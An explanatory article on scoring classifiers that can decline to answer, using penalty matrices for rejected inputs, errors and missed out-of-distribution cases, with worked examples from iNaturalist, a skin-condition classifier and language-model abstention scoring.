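# Cost-sensitive evaluation of reject options and out-of-distribution detection

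## Classifiers that can decline to answer, and how they go wrong

A classifier is a program that assigns an input, such as a photograph, to one of a fixed list of classes. An ordinary classifier returns a class for every input, even a photograph that is too blurred to read or shows something not on the list. A classifier with a reject option can decline to predict and leave the case to a person or a further test. Cost-sensitive evaluation assigns a penalty to each kind of mistake, including needless rejections, and compares systems by their average penalty per input. The same approach covers out-of-distribution detection, the task of recognising inputs that belong to none of the classes a classifier has learned.

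Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues (2025), in *Classification with Reject Option*, trace most of the work on the reject option to two papers by C. K. Chow, from 1957 and 1970, on the best rule for rejecting and on how the rejection rate relates to the error rate of the remaining predictions. Medicine is one reason for the renewed interest. Kompa, Snoek and Beam (2021), in *Second opinion needed*, argued that medical systems should be able to answer "I don't know", and noted that four of the most widely cited medical machine-learning models since 2016 had no way to do so.

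### Scores and thresholds

iNaturalist is a website and app where people post photographs of plants and animals, and where a computer vision model suggests what each photograph shows. Suppose someone uploads an orange butterfly. A typical classifier computes a number for every species on its list and rescales the numbers so that they add up to 1, which lets people read them as probabilities. For this butterfly they might come out as 0.55 for the painted lady, 0.40 for the American lady (a close relative) and 0.05 spread over everything else. The largest of them, 0.55, can serve as the confidence score.

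The operator then picks a threshold, such as 0.7. If the confidence score is at least 0.7, the system predicts the class with the largest probability; otherwise it rejects the input. The butterfly's score is below 0.7, so the system rejects it. With a threshold of 0.5, the user would have seen "painted lady". A higher threshold leads to more rejections and, if predictions with higher scores are more often correct, a lower error rate among the predictions that remain.

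Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues point out in their 2021 survey, *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, that the score often only has to rank inputs correctly and need not be an accurate probability, because the decision depends only on which side of the threshold an input falls.

### Two reasons to reject

The butterfly is a case of ambiguity. Both candidate species are on the list, but the photograph does not show which one it is, perhaps because the distinguishing marks are out of view. Hendrickx and colleagues give two causes of ambiguity that no amount of training data can remove. The classes may overlap in the input features, or the model may be too simple to represent the true boundary between them.

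The other reason is novelty, where the input is unlike the training data. An inlier is an input that belongs to one of the classes the classifier learned to name, and an outlier belongs to none of them. (Researchers also call these "in-distribution" and "out-of-distribution" inputs, or ID and OOD.) According to iNaturalist's help page *Which taxa are included in the computer vision suggestions?*, last modified in November 2024, a species needs at least 100 photographs and 60 observations to be included in the model. If a beetle species has only forty photographs on the site, a photograph of it is therefore an outlier, even if an entomologist could easily name the species.

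So the people who assemble the training data decide what counts as an outlier. In *Does Your Dermatology Classifier Know What It Doesn't Know?*, Guha Roy, Ren and colleagues (2021) at Google also set the cutoff at 100 cases, which made 26 common skin conditions inliers and 199 rarer ones outliers. Together, the rarer conditions made up about 20% of the cases in the tele-dermatology data the group drew from.

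An input can also belong to a known class and still look strange. iNaturalist warns users that its model probably won't work well on pinned insects, because most of its training photographs show insects in the wild. Heng and Soh (2025), in *Know When to Abstain*, give the example of a model trained on photographs of cats and then given paintings of cats. They call this covariate shift, and call the arrival of new classes semantic shift. Novelty rejection in the survey's sense covers both, since it applies to any input too unlike the training examples. The inlier/outlier distinction depends only on class, so rejecting a painted cat or a pinned insect of a listed species counts as rejecting an inlier.

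A confidence score that works for ambiguous cases can still fail on species outside the classifier's list. The probabilities add up to 1 over the listed species, with nothing set aside for "none of these", so the classifier may well give most of the probability for an unlisted beetle to a single lookalike. Guha Roy and colleagues cite earlier findings that deep learning models often make over-confident predictions on outliers.

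*Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection* (Franc, Prusa and Paplham, 2023) illustrates the failure with an artificial example. Each input is a single number. The three known classes follow bell curves centred on −1, 1 and 3, while the outliers cluster tightly around 3, where they overlap the third class. At that point, even an ideal classifier that knows the exact distributions of the known classes gives the third class a probability of about 0.91. The target was to accept at least 70% of the inliers and at most 20% of the outliers. Rejecting the inputs with the highest chance of a classification error could not meet that target at any threshold. Rejecting the inputs that were most likely under the outlier distribution, relative to the inlier distribution, did meet it. The example is deliberately difficult, and nobody knows the exact distributions in practice, but it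 shows that the best possible detector of ambiguity can be a poor detector of outliers.

Some techniques distinguish between the two reasons for declining, ambiguity and novelty. In conformal prediction, as Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues apply it to a choice between two classes, the system pairs the new input with each class in turn and measures how strange the pairing is compared with earlier examples. It keeps the class if, say, more than 5% of the examples are at least as strange. The system makes a prediction only when exactly one class remains. It declines when both remain, because the input is ambiguous, and when neither does, because it treats the input as novel.

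### Five outcomes

Imagine 1,000 photographs, 800 of listed species and 200 of unlisted ones. The system rejects 200 of the inliers and 160 of the outliers. Among the inliers it accepts, it names the wrong species 70 times. Every photograph then falls under one of five outcomes:

| | Predicts the right class | Predicts a wrong class | Rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Inliers** | 530 (correct prediction) | 70 (accepted error) | 200 (rejected inlier) | 800 |
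| **Outliers** | impossible | 40 (missed outlier) | 160 (correctly rejected outlier) | 200 |
| **Total** | 530 | 110 | 360 | 1,000 |

One cell is impossible because an outlier's true class is not on the list, so any prediction on it is wrong. (A real system might fall back on a broader group such as a genus; the example ignores that.)

The bottom row is roughly what a user sees. iNaturalist's *Vision Model Updates* sorts results into "Right", "Wrong" and "Unable to determine". The last category is for cases where the model was not confident enough to make a suggestion. That tally would put 360 of the table's photographs under "Unable to determine" and hide that 200 of them showed species the model had learned.

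Four measures summarise the table. Coverage, as Franc and colleagues use the term, is the share of inliers on which the system predicts, which here is 600 of 800, or 75%. Hendrickx and colleagues instead use the share of all inputs, which gives 640 of 1,000, or 64%. The two definitions agree when a test set contains no outliers.

Selective risk is the average loss on the inliers the system accepts. If a wrong prediction has a loss of 1 and a right one has a loss of 0, selective risk is the error rate among accepted inliers, here 70 of 600, or 11.7%. Outlier recall is the share of all outliers that the system rejects, here 160 of 200, or 80%. The outlier share, written π, is the fraction of all inputs that are outliers, here 200 of 1,000, or 0.2.

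Selective risk excludes missed outliers, so it understates the error rate that users experience. Of the 640 predictions the system makes, 110 (17.2%) are wrong. That figure also depends on π. If outliers made up half of the inputs, with coverage, selective risk and outlier recall unchanged, about 30% of the predictions would be wrong. Franc and colleagues note that the benchmark datasets in their experiments have an unrealistically high outlier share, above 0.5 in their example, so they used only measures that do not depend on π.

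Outlier recall has its own weakness, because it depends on which outliers the test includes. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023), in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, tested the ODIN detector on a classifier of small pictures of animals and vehicles. With the threshold set to keep 95% of the inliers, ODIN missed 4.3% of the outliers from tinyImageNet, 11.4% of those from LSUN, a collection of scenes, and 50.9% of those from SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. A recall of 80% in the table above would likewise hold only for beetles and butterflies resembling the 200 in the test.

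### The positive-class convention

Anyone who reads the literature on outlier detection will meet "true positive rate" (TPR) and "false positive rate" (FPR) more often than coverage and outlier recall. These terms come from two-way tests, where one answer is "positive" and the other "negative". The trouble is that researchers disagree about which is which. The same 1,000 photographs give these figures:

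| | "True positive rate" | "False positive rate" |
|---|---|---|
| **Inliers are positive** | Inliers accepted: 600/800 = 75% (coverage) | Outliers accepted: 40/200 = 20% (1 minus outlier recall) |
| **Outliers are positive** | Outliers rejected: 160/200 = 80% (outlier recall) | Inliers rejected: 200/800 = 25% (1 minus coverage) |

A false positive is thus a missed outlier in some papers and a rejected inlier in others. The confusion does the most harm with a popular measure, the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate (FPR95 or FPR@95). If inliers are positive, the researcher sets the threshold so that the system accepts 95% of the inliers (760 of the 800) and reports the share of outliers it also accepts. If outliers are positive, the researcher sets the threshold so that the system rejects 95% of the outliers (190 of the 200) and reports the share of inliers it also rejects. The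 two figures use different thresholds and measure errors on different populations, so no formula converts one into the other without the underlying scores.

Papers disagree about whether inliers or outliers are the positive class. The paper that introduced ODIN, *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017), treats inliers as positive, as do *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) and Franc and colleagues. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues treat outliers as positive. They also found papers that never state their choice, and two recent works that report different metrics under the name FPR@95. *No True State-of-the-Art?* (2021) uses the name FNR@95, a false negative rate, for what Hendrycks and colleagues called FPR@95 in 2019. According to *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects*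 (2023), studies that cite one another switch between the two versions without explicitly saying so.

Before comparing figures from two papers, it therefore helps to check how each paper defines "positive" and convert the figures to coverage and outlier recall. If either paper leaves the term undefined, the comparison relies on a guess about what it means.

### Trading one mistake against another

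No single one of the five counts is enough to determine which of two systems is better. A system that rejects all 1,000 photographs has no accepted errors and misses no outliers, so its outlier recall is 100%, but it is useless because it never names a species. A system that predicts on every photograph rejects no inliers and has 100% coverage, but it misses all 200 outliers. Hendrickx and colleagues call both extremes inadequate for practical use. Real systems fall between these extremes, and one system is usually better than another on some counts and worse on others. Summary scores do not solve this problem. Franc and colleagues report that the two most common ones, AUROC and OSCR, often rank the same methods in completely reversed order.

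Suppose the operator of the species classifier raises the threshold, so that the system rejects 320 inliers instead of 200. Accepted errors fall from 70 to 30 and missed outliers from 40 to 16, so the change avoids 64 mistakes. Correct predictions also fall, from 530 to 450, so 80 of the newly rejected inliers were rejected needlessly. The other 40 would have been errors, though someone still has to look at them. The change therefore adds 1.25 needless rejections for each mistake it avoids.

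The counts alone don't show whether that trade is worthwhile. A hobbyist who gets no name for a common butterfly loses a minute, and a wrong name may do little more harm. In a skin clinic, a needless rejection takes up a dermatologist's time, while a missed outlier may be a serious disease labelled as harmless. Penalties quantify this difference by setting how many needless rejections are worth accepting to avoid one mistake.

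## A published example: a skin-condition classifier scored with penalties

In 2021, Guha Roy and colleagues used penalties of this kind to compare two systems that name skin conditions from photographs. Most of their paper, published in *Medical Image Analysis* in January 2022, is about a new way of training a classifier to recognise rare conditions. Towards the end, they use the penalties in a "model trust analysis" to estimate roughly what the improvement would mean in practice. Two of the researchers summarised the paper on Google's research blog later that January, in *Does Your Medical Image Classifier Know What It Doesn’t Know?* (Guha Roy and Ren, 2022).

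### Common and rare conditions

Many tests of outlier detection use outliers that look nothing like the inliers, such as photographs of house numbers given to a classifier of animals and vehicles. Outliers are harder to detect among skin conditions, because a rare rash can look much like a common one. Researchers call this problem near-OOD detection, and Guha Roy and Ren compare it to telling a pickup truck from other trucks.

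Some of the 199 rare conditions that served as outliers had only a single case. The group divided the data into three parts:

| | Inlier conditions | Inlier cases | Outlier conditions | Outlier cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Training** | 26 | 8,854 | 68 | 1,111 |
| **Validation** | 26 | 1,251 | 66 | 1,082 |
| **Test** | 26 | 1,192 | 65 | 937 |

All 26 common conditions appear in the training set, the validation set (which developers use to choose settings) and the test set, because the classifier has to learn them and then identify them in new patients. Each rare condition appears in only one of the three sets, so a system can't do well on the test outliers by memorizing what those conditions look like. The split imitates a clinic, where a patient may have a condition that the training data never included.

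The split also changes the share of outliers. Outliers make up about 22% of all cases in the table, but 11% of the training cases and 44% of the test cases, because the group put most of the inlier cases into the training set and spread the outlier cases almost evenly across the sets.

The mix of common conditions varies between clinics too. A more recent paper, *Closing the AI generalisation gap by adjusting for dermatology condition distribution differences*, compared the data behind one dermatology classifier with cases from Stanford. Skin infections were more common at Stanford, while acne, eczema and psoriasis were less common.

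### The two systems

The simpler way to use the rare conditions in training is to put them all into one extra class, called a reject bucket. The classifier then has 27 classes, 26 for the common conditions and one for "something else". The probability it gives to the extra class can serve as its outlier score. Unlike a high confidence score in the butterfly example, a high outlier score means the system should reject the input.

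Guha Roy and colleagues instead gave each of the 68 rare training conditions a class of its own, which makes 94 classes in total. The outlier score is the sum of the probabilities for the rare ones. If classes 1 to 26 are the common conditions and classes 27 to 94 the rare ones, the score for an input x is

p₂₇(x) + p₂₈(x) + … + p₉₄(x).

Suppose a patient has a rare condition that was not in the training set. The classifier can't name it, but the photograph may resemble several of the rare conditions it did learn. It might give eczema a probability of 0.35, the other common conditions a total of 0.10, and spread the remaining 0.55 over twenty rare conditions. Eczema is the most probable single class, so a system that used only the top class would output "eczema". With a threshold of 0.4, this system rejects the case because the outlier score is 0.55.

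To encourage this behaviour during training, the group designed the hierarchical outlier detection (HOD) loss. A loss function measures the error that training tries to reduce. The HOD loss has a fine-grained part, which is high when the classifier gives little probability to the exact condition, and a coarse part, which is high when the classifier gives its probability to the wrong category, common or rare. If a training photograph shows one rare condition and the classifier favours another rare one, the fine-grained part is high but the coarse part is low, because confusing two rare conditions does not harm the decision to reject.

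The two parts run in parallel. Guha Roy and Ren report that this worked better than first sorting cases into common and rare and then naming the condition, because the first step could become a bottleneck and make the naming worse.

The group used AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, to measure how well a score separates inliers from outliers. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen outlier has a higher outlier score than a randomly chosen inlier, with ties counting as half. A perfect detector gets 100%, and an uninformative score gets 50%.

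The researchers tried both methods on networks that had been pretrained on other images in four ways. Some used ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and others used SimCLR, a method that learns from images without labels. The HOD loss had a higher AUROC than the reject bucket in all four cases, by 2.0 to 3.8 percentage points. The largest gain was from 75.6% to 79.4%, which was also the best result for a single network.

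An ensemble combines the outputs of several separately trained models, usually of the same design. Guha Roy and colleagues built a "diverse ensemble", whose models differ in how they first learned from other images and in whether they use the HOD loss or a reject bucket. They report that it was better than an ordinary ensemble both at telling common conditions from rare ones and at naming the common ones. The baseline in their cost analysis was a reject-bucket system. They also compared outlier detection across skin types and across conditions of different risk levels, and report gains over the baseline there too.

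AUROC doesn't measure whether the system classifies inliers correctly, and inlier accuracy excludes outliers. The penalties were a way to evaluate inlier classification and outlier detection together.

### The penalties

The researchers set a penalty for each outcome:

| | Predicts the right class | Predicts a wrong class | Rejects |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Inlier** | 0 | 1 (accepted error) | 0.5 (rejected inlier) |
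| **Outlier** | impossible | 1 (missed outlier) | 0 |

Accepted errors and missed outliers have the same penalty because, as Guha Roy and Ren explain, both can erode the user's trust in the model. In each case the user gets the name of a condition that the patient doesn't have. A rejected inlier has half that penalty. The system has failed to name a condition it was trained to recognize, but it shows that the prediction is uncertain, and the user can seek further guidance.

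Guha Roy gave a similar reason in an *Ask a Techspert* interview on Google's blog (Conroy, 2022). He said the model can take a safer course, such as deferring to human experts, instead of guessing inaccurately. He also mentioned DermAssist, a Google product then in development, as an example of a tool meant to support both clinicians and the general public. The "further guidance" could therefore be a specialist's opinion for a family doctor or a first appointment for someone who has photographed a rash at home, and the penalty is 0.5 in both cases.

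Guha Roy and Ren call the numbers simplifications, because real situations are more complex and involve many unknowns. They say the numbers allow only "qualitative approximations" of the effect on users.

The 1,000 photographs from the species example show how the table turns counts into a cost. At the original threshold there were 70 accepted errors, 200 rejected inliers and 40 missed outliers. The total penalty is

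70 × 1 + 200 × 0.5 + 40 × 1 = 210,

or 0.210 per photograph. Raising the threshold left 30 accepted errors, 320 rejected inliers and 16 missed outliers, which gives

30 × 1 + 320 × 0.5 + 16 × 1 = 206,

or 0.206 per photograph. With these penalties the stricter threshold is very slightly better. It avoids 64 mistakes at a cost of 1 each and adds 120 rejected inliers at 0.5 each, for a net saving of 4. The 120 include 40 photographs that the system would have named wrongly. They cost 0.5 like the rest, since the table makes no distinction between rejecting an inlier that the system would have got right and rejecting one that it would have got wrong.

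The terminology changed slightly between versions of the work. In an abstract on Google's publications page, Guha Roy and colleagues call the method a "cost metric to approximate downstream clinical impact". In the journal abstract, they introduce "a cost matrix for model trust analysis". The blog post has a "penalty" matrix, still with values of 0, 0.5 and 1.

In the "model trust analysis", the researchers compared each system's output with the correct label for the test case, looked up the penalty and added up the results. They did not measure anyone's trust, but assumed that wrong predictions erode a patient's or doctor's trust and that rejections do less damage.

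### Comparing the systems at the same outlier recall

The cost depends on the threshold, so the researchers had to decide which thresholds to compare. Using the same threshold for both systems would have been misleading because their scores are calibrated differently. An outlier score of 0.3 might be high for one system and ordinary for the other. At a threshold of 0.3, the first might reject 60% of the outliers and the second 90%, so a difference in cost would partly reflect how strict each system was at that threshold.

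Guha Roy and colleagues therefore plotted their results against outlier recall. Suppose the recall is to be 80%. For each system separately, one finds the threshold at which it rejects 750 of the 937 test outliers. The two thresholds may be quite different numbers. One then applies each system's threshold to the 1,192 inliers, counts the accepted errors and rejected inliers, and adds up the penalties. Repeating this for other levels of recall gives a curve for each system. (The caption in the blog post uses the letter τ for outlier recall, which can confuse readers who know it as a symbol for the threshold.)

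At 80% recall, each system misses 187 outliers, though not necessarily the same ones, which adds 187 to its total cost. Any difference in total cost must therefore come from the inliers. Suppose one system accepts 100 more inliers than the other and classifies 80 of them correctly and 20 wrongly, while the two systems treat all other inliers alike. Its rejection penalties are lower by 50 and its error penalties are higher by 20, so its total cost is lower by 30.

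A better outlier score can reduce the cost even when the number of missed outliers stays fixed. A system that more consistently gives common conditions lower outlier scores than rare ones can reach 80% recall while rejecting fewer inliers. Classifying the common conditions more accurately also reduces the cost, because fewer of the accepted inliers become errors. The diverse ensemble did better on both AUROC and inlier accuracy.

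### The reported curves

The diverse ensemble had a lower estimated cost than the baseline at every level of outlier recall, so under these penalties the choice between the two systems doesn't depend on how many outliers the operator wants to catch. Guha Roy and Ren describe the ensemble's cost as "much lower" across all the settings at which the system could be run, but they show the gap in a plot and give no cost figures in the text.

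The choice of threshold affects the total cost, because a stricter threshold catches more outliers but also rejects more patients with common conditions, at a penalty of 0.5 each. The outlier recall that minimizes the cost depends on the penalties and on the test set, where 44% of cases are outliers.

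## Setting the penalties

Anyone who scores a system other than the skin-condition classifier, or the same classifier in a different clinic, has to choose new penalties. Franc and colleagues give a general matrix for this purpose:

| | Predicts the right class | Predicts a wrong class | Rejects |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Inlier** | 0 | ℓ (accepted error) | ε₁ (rejected inlier) |
| **Outlier** | impossible | ε₂ (missed outlier) | ε₃ (correctly rejected outlier) |

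The loss ℓ may depend on the true and predicted classes, while ε₁, ε₂ and ε₃ are single numbers. Franc and colleagues assume only that ε₂ is larger than ε₃, so that rejecting an outlier is better than assigning it a class. In the skin-condition study, ℓ = 1, ε₁ = 0.5, ε₂ = 1 and ε₃ = 0.

### What each entry should contain

Penalties are easiest to compare when they are all measured from the same baseline. A convenient baseline is an immediate, correct answer, which has a penalty of zero, so every other penalty is the extra loss relative to it.

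The loss for an accepted error, ℓ, is the harm caused by naming the wrong condition. A patient may use the wrong cream or stop worrying about something serious, and weeks may pass before anyone corrects the mistake. ℓ also includes the resources needed to correct it. If a doctor checks every suggestion and overrules most of the wrong ones, ℓ is smaller because fewer errors reach the patient.

The penalty for a rejected inlier, ε₁, is the loss from having to get the answer some other way. Perini and Davis (2023) point out in *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection with Rejection* that a rejection typically requires a person to step in. The penalty therefore includes that person's time, the patient's wait and the lost benefit of an instant answer. Some patients will never book the appointment, and some reviewers will get the case wrong, so ε₁ should also include a share of those harms.

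A missed outlier causes the same kinds of harm as an accepted error, but the harm can be greater or smaller. A rare condition may be more dangerous than the common one it resembles, and a doctor who has already seen a plausible diagnosis may be slower to consider the rare one. If the rare conditions a clinic sees are mostly harmless, ε₂ may be smaller than ℓ.

ε₃ should be above 0 even though the system's decision was correct, because a dermatologist still has to see the patient and the patient still has to wait. If the review and the wait account for all of ε₁, and rare cases take no longer than common ones, ε₃ should equal ε₁. It should be higher if rare cases take longer or if reviewers get them wrong more often.

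Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, finds a similar problem in the German credit dataset, a collection of loan applications used to test classifiers. Its cost matrix assigns a cost of 5 to lending to someone who defaults, 1 to refusing someone who would have repaid, and 0 to refusing someone who would have defaulted. Elkan objects that refusing either applicant has the same effect on the bank's cash, so both refusals should have the same cost.

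He checks the matrix with four applicants, one for each combination of decision and outcome. If a repaid loan earns 1 and a default loses 5, the bank loses 4 overall. With four repaid loans it would gain 4, a difference of 8. The matrix gives these two cases total costs of 6 and 0, a difference of only 6.

Changing ε₃ can also change which system has the lower cost. With the skin-condition penalties, the species classifier cost 0.210 per photograph at its original threshold and 0.206 at the stricter one. Suppose each correctly rejected outlier costs 0.5 because a volunteer has to identify it. The original threshold rejects 160 outliers and the stricter one 184, so the costs rise to 0.290 and 0.298, making the original threshold better.

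That calculation leaves ε₂ at 1, which is right only if nobody reviews the missed outliers. If every missed outlier eventually needs the same review, its penalty is the harm of the wrong name plus the review, or 1.5. The costs are then 0.310 and 0.306, and the stricter threshold again has the lower cost, by the same 0.004 as before.

### Changes that leave every decision the same

The last result is an example of a general rule. Ling and Sheng (2008), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning and the Class Imbalance Problem*, show that adding a constant to the cost of both actions for the same true state changes no decision. The system cannot control whether an input is an outlier, so if predicting and rejecting both cost 0.5 more on outliers, it incurs the extra 0.5 whichever it chooses. Elkan had noted a weaker version, which covers only adding the same constant to every entry of the cost matrix.

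Multiplying every entry by the same positive number also changes nothing, because it only changes the units, like converting euros to cents. Perini and Davis use this in their experiments, noting that setting the penalty for each kind of error to 5 is equivalent to setting it to 1 and dividing the rejection penalty by 5.

Adding a constant does change the percentage difference between systems, however. Suppose the original species classifier has a cost of 0.210 and a rival has a cost of 0.240 on the same photographs, so the original's cost is 12.5% lower. If we add 0.5 to the cost of both actions on an outlier, and outliers make up 20% of the photographs, each system's cost rises by 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. The costs are now 0.310 and 0.340, and the original's is only 8.8% lower, although both systems make the same decisions as before.

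The difference of 0.030 per photograph survived the change, but it would not survive a change of units. A claim such as "12.5% lower cost" therefore means little unless the reader knows the whole matrix, including ε₃ and the outlier share. It is safer to report the difference in a named unit, such as "equivalent to 60 fewer needless rejections per 1,000 photographs". (With ε₁ at 0.5, a difference of 0.030 per photograph is 30 per 1,000, or 60 rejections.)

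By the same rule, the mistake in the German credit matrix does not change lending decisions. Subtracting 1 from both entries for applicants who would repay gives the matrix Elkan wanted, in which refusals cost 0 and repaid loans earn 1. The mistake does distort comparisons of totals for different mixes of applicants, as in Elkan's example. Similarly, setting ε₃ to 0 is harmless when two systems face the same test cases and ε₂ contains only the extra harm of a miss, but it is misleading when someone compares two clinics, because the clinic with more rare conditions needs more dermatologists even if its classifier never makes a mistake.

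Elkan also gives conditions for a cost matrix to be reasonable. A wrong action should cost more than the right one for the same true state. If one action never costs more than another, whatever the true state, the second action is never needed. For example, if ε₁ is 0 and ε₂ is larger than ε₃, rejecting never costs more than predicting, so the best system rejects everything. If ε₁ is as large as ℓ, rejecting an inlier never lowers the cost, even when the prediction would have been wrong, so only the risk of an outlier can justify a rejection.

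### Asking for a ratio

These rules reduce the number of judgements needed. If every accepted error has the same penalty, we can set it to 1, and the decisions then depend only on ε₁ and the gap between ε₂ and ε₃.

Ling and Sheng say that domain experts can supply the costs. But Franc and colleagues warn that they are difficult to set in practice because their physical units often differ. A dermatologist's time comes in minutes and the harm of a wrong treatment does not. One way around this is to express everything in needless referrals. One might ask the dermatologist:

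*The system could have named ten common rashes correctly, but it sent all ten patients to you. Is that better or worse than giving one patient with a common rash the wrong name?*

If the dermatologist prefers ten needless referrals to one accepted error, the number of referrals goes up, and if the dermatologist prefers the error, it goes down. If the dermatologist has no preference at ten, one accepted error is as bad as ten needless referrals, so ε₁ = 0.1. The skin-condition study's value of 0.5 means that one accepted error is as bad as two needless referrals.

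The gap between ε₂ and ε₃ also comes from asking the dermatologist how many needless referrals would be as bad as naming one rare condition wrongly instead of referring it. If the answer is 30, the gap is 30 × 0.1 = 3. Together, the answers imply that missing one rare condition is as bad as naming three common ones wrongly. This comparison is worth checking with the dermatologist directly. If they think the two mistakes are about equally bad, at least one of the earlier answers needs to change.

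The question should specify that the system would have been right about the referred patients, since referring a patient whose rash it would have misnamed prevents an error. It should also say what happens after a wrong name, because a dermatologist who imagines a quick correction will give a smaller number than one who imagines a missed cancer. Patients may answer differently from the people who do the reviews, and it is better to keep both answers than to average them.

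The answers can then be used to choose between thresholds. Moving the species classifier to its stricter threshold avoids 64 mistakes but rejects 120 more inliers. With ε₃ at 0 and a penalty of 1 for both kinds of mistake, the two thresholds have the same total penalty when ε₁ = 64/120, or about 0.53. Someone who thinks a wrong name is as bad as two rejected inliers should therefore use the stricter threshold, while someone who thinks it is only as bad as one and a half should keep the original.

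Franc and colleagues also propose a way to avoid specifying penalties. The operator sets a minimum share of inliers to accept and a maximum share of outliers to miss, then minimizes the selective risk within those limits. This suits an operator with a fixed requirement. But someone still has to decide how many extra rejected inliers a lower miss rate is worth, and an operator can easily set a limit without noticing that tradeoff.

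### When some confusions are worse than others

A single ℓ treats every wrong name alike. PRTools, a pattern-recognition toolbox for MATLAB, includes a small example that does not. The classifier has to tell apples, pears and bananas apart, and calling a pear an apple is nine times as bad as any other confusion:

| True class | Predicts apple | Predicts pear | Predicts banana | Rejects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
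| **Apple** | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.2 |
| **Pear** | 9 | 0 | 1 | 0.2 |
| **Banana** | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.2 |

Suppose the classifier gives a fruit a probability of 0.90 for apple, 0.08 for pear and 0.02 for banana. Predicting "apple" has an expected cost of 9 × 0.08 + 1 × 0.02 = 0.74. Rejecting costs 0.2, so the system should reject. If the probabilities for apple and pear are swapped, predicting "pear" has an expected cost of 1 × 0.08 + 1 × 0.02 = 0.10, so the system should predict "pear". The confidence score is 0.90 in both cases, so no single threshold on that score can give the right decision for both fruits.

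In a skin clinic, mistaking a melanoma for a harmless mole is worse than the reverse. But a full penalty table for 26 conditions has 26 × 25 = 650 possible confusions, too many for anyone to set each penalty carefully. A practical compromise is to sort the conditions into a few risk groups and set one penalty for each pair of groups.

The fruit table has no row for outliers. PRTools describes the reject column as an outlier class, but every fruit in the example belongs to one of the three known classes. A fourth row, for outliers, would need a penalty for each known class the system might wrongly assign them to. These penalties can differ too, because a patient with a dangerous rare condition is likely to wait longer for care if the system labels it "eczema" than if it labels it "possible skin cancer". Penalties can also vary from one patient to the next, which a table with one row per class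 cannot express.

### An upper limit on the rejection penalty

Perini and Davis give an upper limit for the rejection penalty in anomaly detection, where a detector labels each input "normal" or "anomaly", for example to spot fraudulent payments. The detector is meant to label anomalies even though they often look unlike most of the data, so it rejects an input only when the correct label is unclear.

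Let γ be the share of anomalies, c_fp the cost of a false alarm, c_fn the cost of a missed anomaly and c_r the cost of a rejection. The limit is

c_r ≤ min{(1 − γ)c_fp, γc_fn}.

Perini, Giannuzzi and Davis (2023) explain in *How to Allocate your Label Budget?* why the cost of a rejection needs an upper limit. If a proportion γ of inputs are anomalies, a detector that always answers "anomaly" has an average cost of (1 − γ)c_fp from false alarms, and one that always answers "normal" has an average cost of γc_fn from missed anomalies. If a rejection costs more than the smaller of these, an operator could do better by always giving the same answer than by rejecting inputs. With 5% anomalies and a cost of 1 for each kind of error, a rejection can cost at most 0.05, one-twentieth of the cost of an error.

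The formula for the limit does not match the cost function in the two papers. Both papers define the cost with class-conditional error rates, such as the share of *anomalies* that the detector misses, but the formula requires joint rates, such as the share of *all inputs* that are missed anomalies. If a detector always answers "normal", its class-conditional miss rate is 1 and its joint miss rate is γ. Only the joint rate gives the cost of γc_fn in the limit. The proof of the cost bound in Perini and Davis also assumes that the miss rate is at most γ, which is true only of the joint rate.

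The class-conditional and joint miss rates differ greatly when anomalies are rare. If 5% of inputs are anomalies and the detector misses half of them, the class-conditional rate adds 0.5 to the cost and the joint rate adds 0.025. Computing the average penalty per input requires the joint rate.

Even with joint rates, the limit is stricter than it needs to be. It guarantees that rejecting every input costs no more than always giving the same answer, but a reject option can be useful when it rejects only some inputs. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 inputs are obviously normal, and the other 100 look alike but half of them are anomalies. The share of anomalies is 5%, so the limit is 0.05. Suppose also that a rejection costs 0.2, four times the limit. Always answering "normal" causes 50 errors, a cost of 0.05 per input. Rejecting only the 100 doubtful inputs costs 100 × 0.2 = 20, or 0.02 per input,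 so the reject option is useful here despite exceeding the limit.

When there are two classes and either error costs 1, rejection can reduce the cost only if its penalty is below 0.5, because guessing the more likely class is wrong at most half the time. Whether rejection can be useful at a penalty between γ and 0.5 depends on how many inputs are doubtful.

The limit is also a poor substitute for an estimate of what a rejection costs. In their main experiments, both papers set the two error costs to 1 and the rejection penalty to γ, the share of anomalies. Among the datasets that Perini and colleagues used, that share runs from 0.20% in PenDigits to 10.23% in PageBlocks. An error is therefore worth 500 rejections on one dataset and about 10 on the other, and the difference has nothing to do with how much of anyone's time a rejection takes. That may be acceptable for comparing algorithms,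 but a bank or a hospital should start from its own costs.

### Penalties announced in advance

The operator of a skin classifier can use the penalties to set its threshold, so the classifier doesn't need them as input. A language model that answers questions in words often has no visible threshold, and the choice between answering and abstaining happens inside the model. Some recent tests therefore state the penalty in the question.

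Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, proposed this because most tests give 1 point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". A guess can then never lower the score. Under their proposal, the instructions name a confidence level t. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. If the model's chance of being right is p, answering earns

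p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

points on average, which is above 0 only when p is greater than t. The penalty is 1 point at t = 0.5 and 9 points at t = 0.9. At t = 0.75 it is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The 2025 paper prints 2 for this case, which is a slip. With a penalty of 2, answering would pay above a confidence of two thirds.)

Human exams have long used similar rules. Kalai and colleagues mention India's JEE, NEET and GATE, and earlier versions of the American SAT. They write that the ideal penalty might reflect likely harm in the real world, but consider this impractical because the harm depends on the question, the application and the users. They argue that announcing the penalty is fair because every model is given the rule, so the grading is objective even if t is somewhat arbitrary. However, a good score at t = 0.75 shows only that a model suits users whose costs match that level, and nobody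 has checked whether any real users' costs do.

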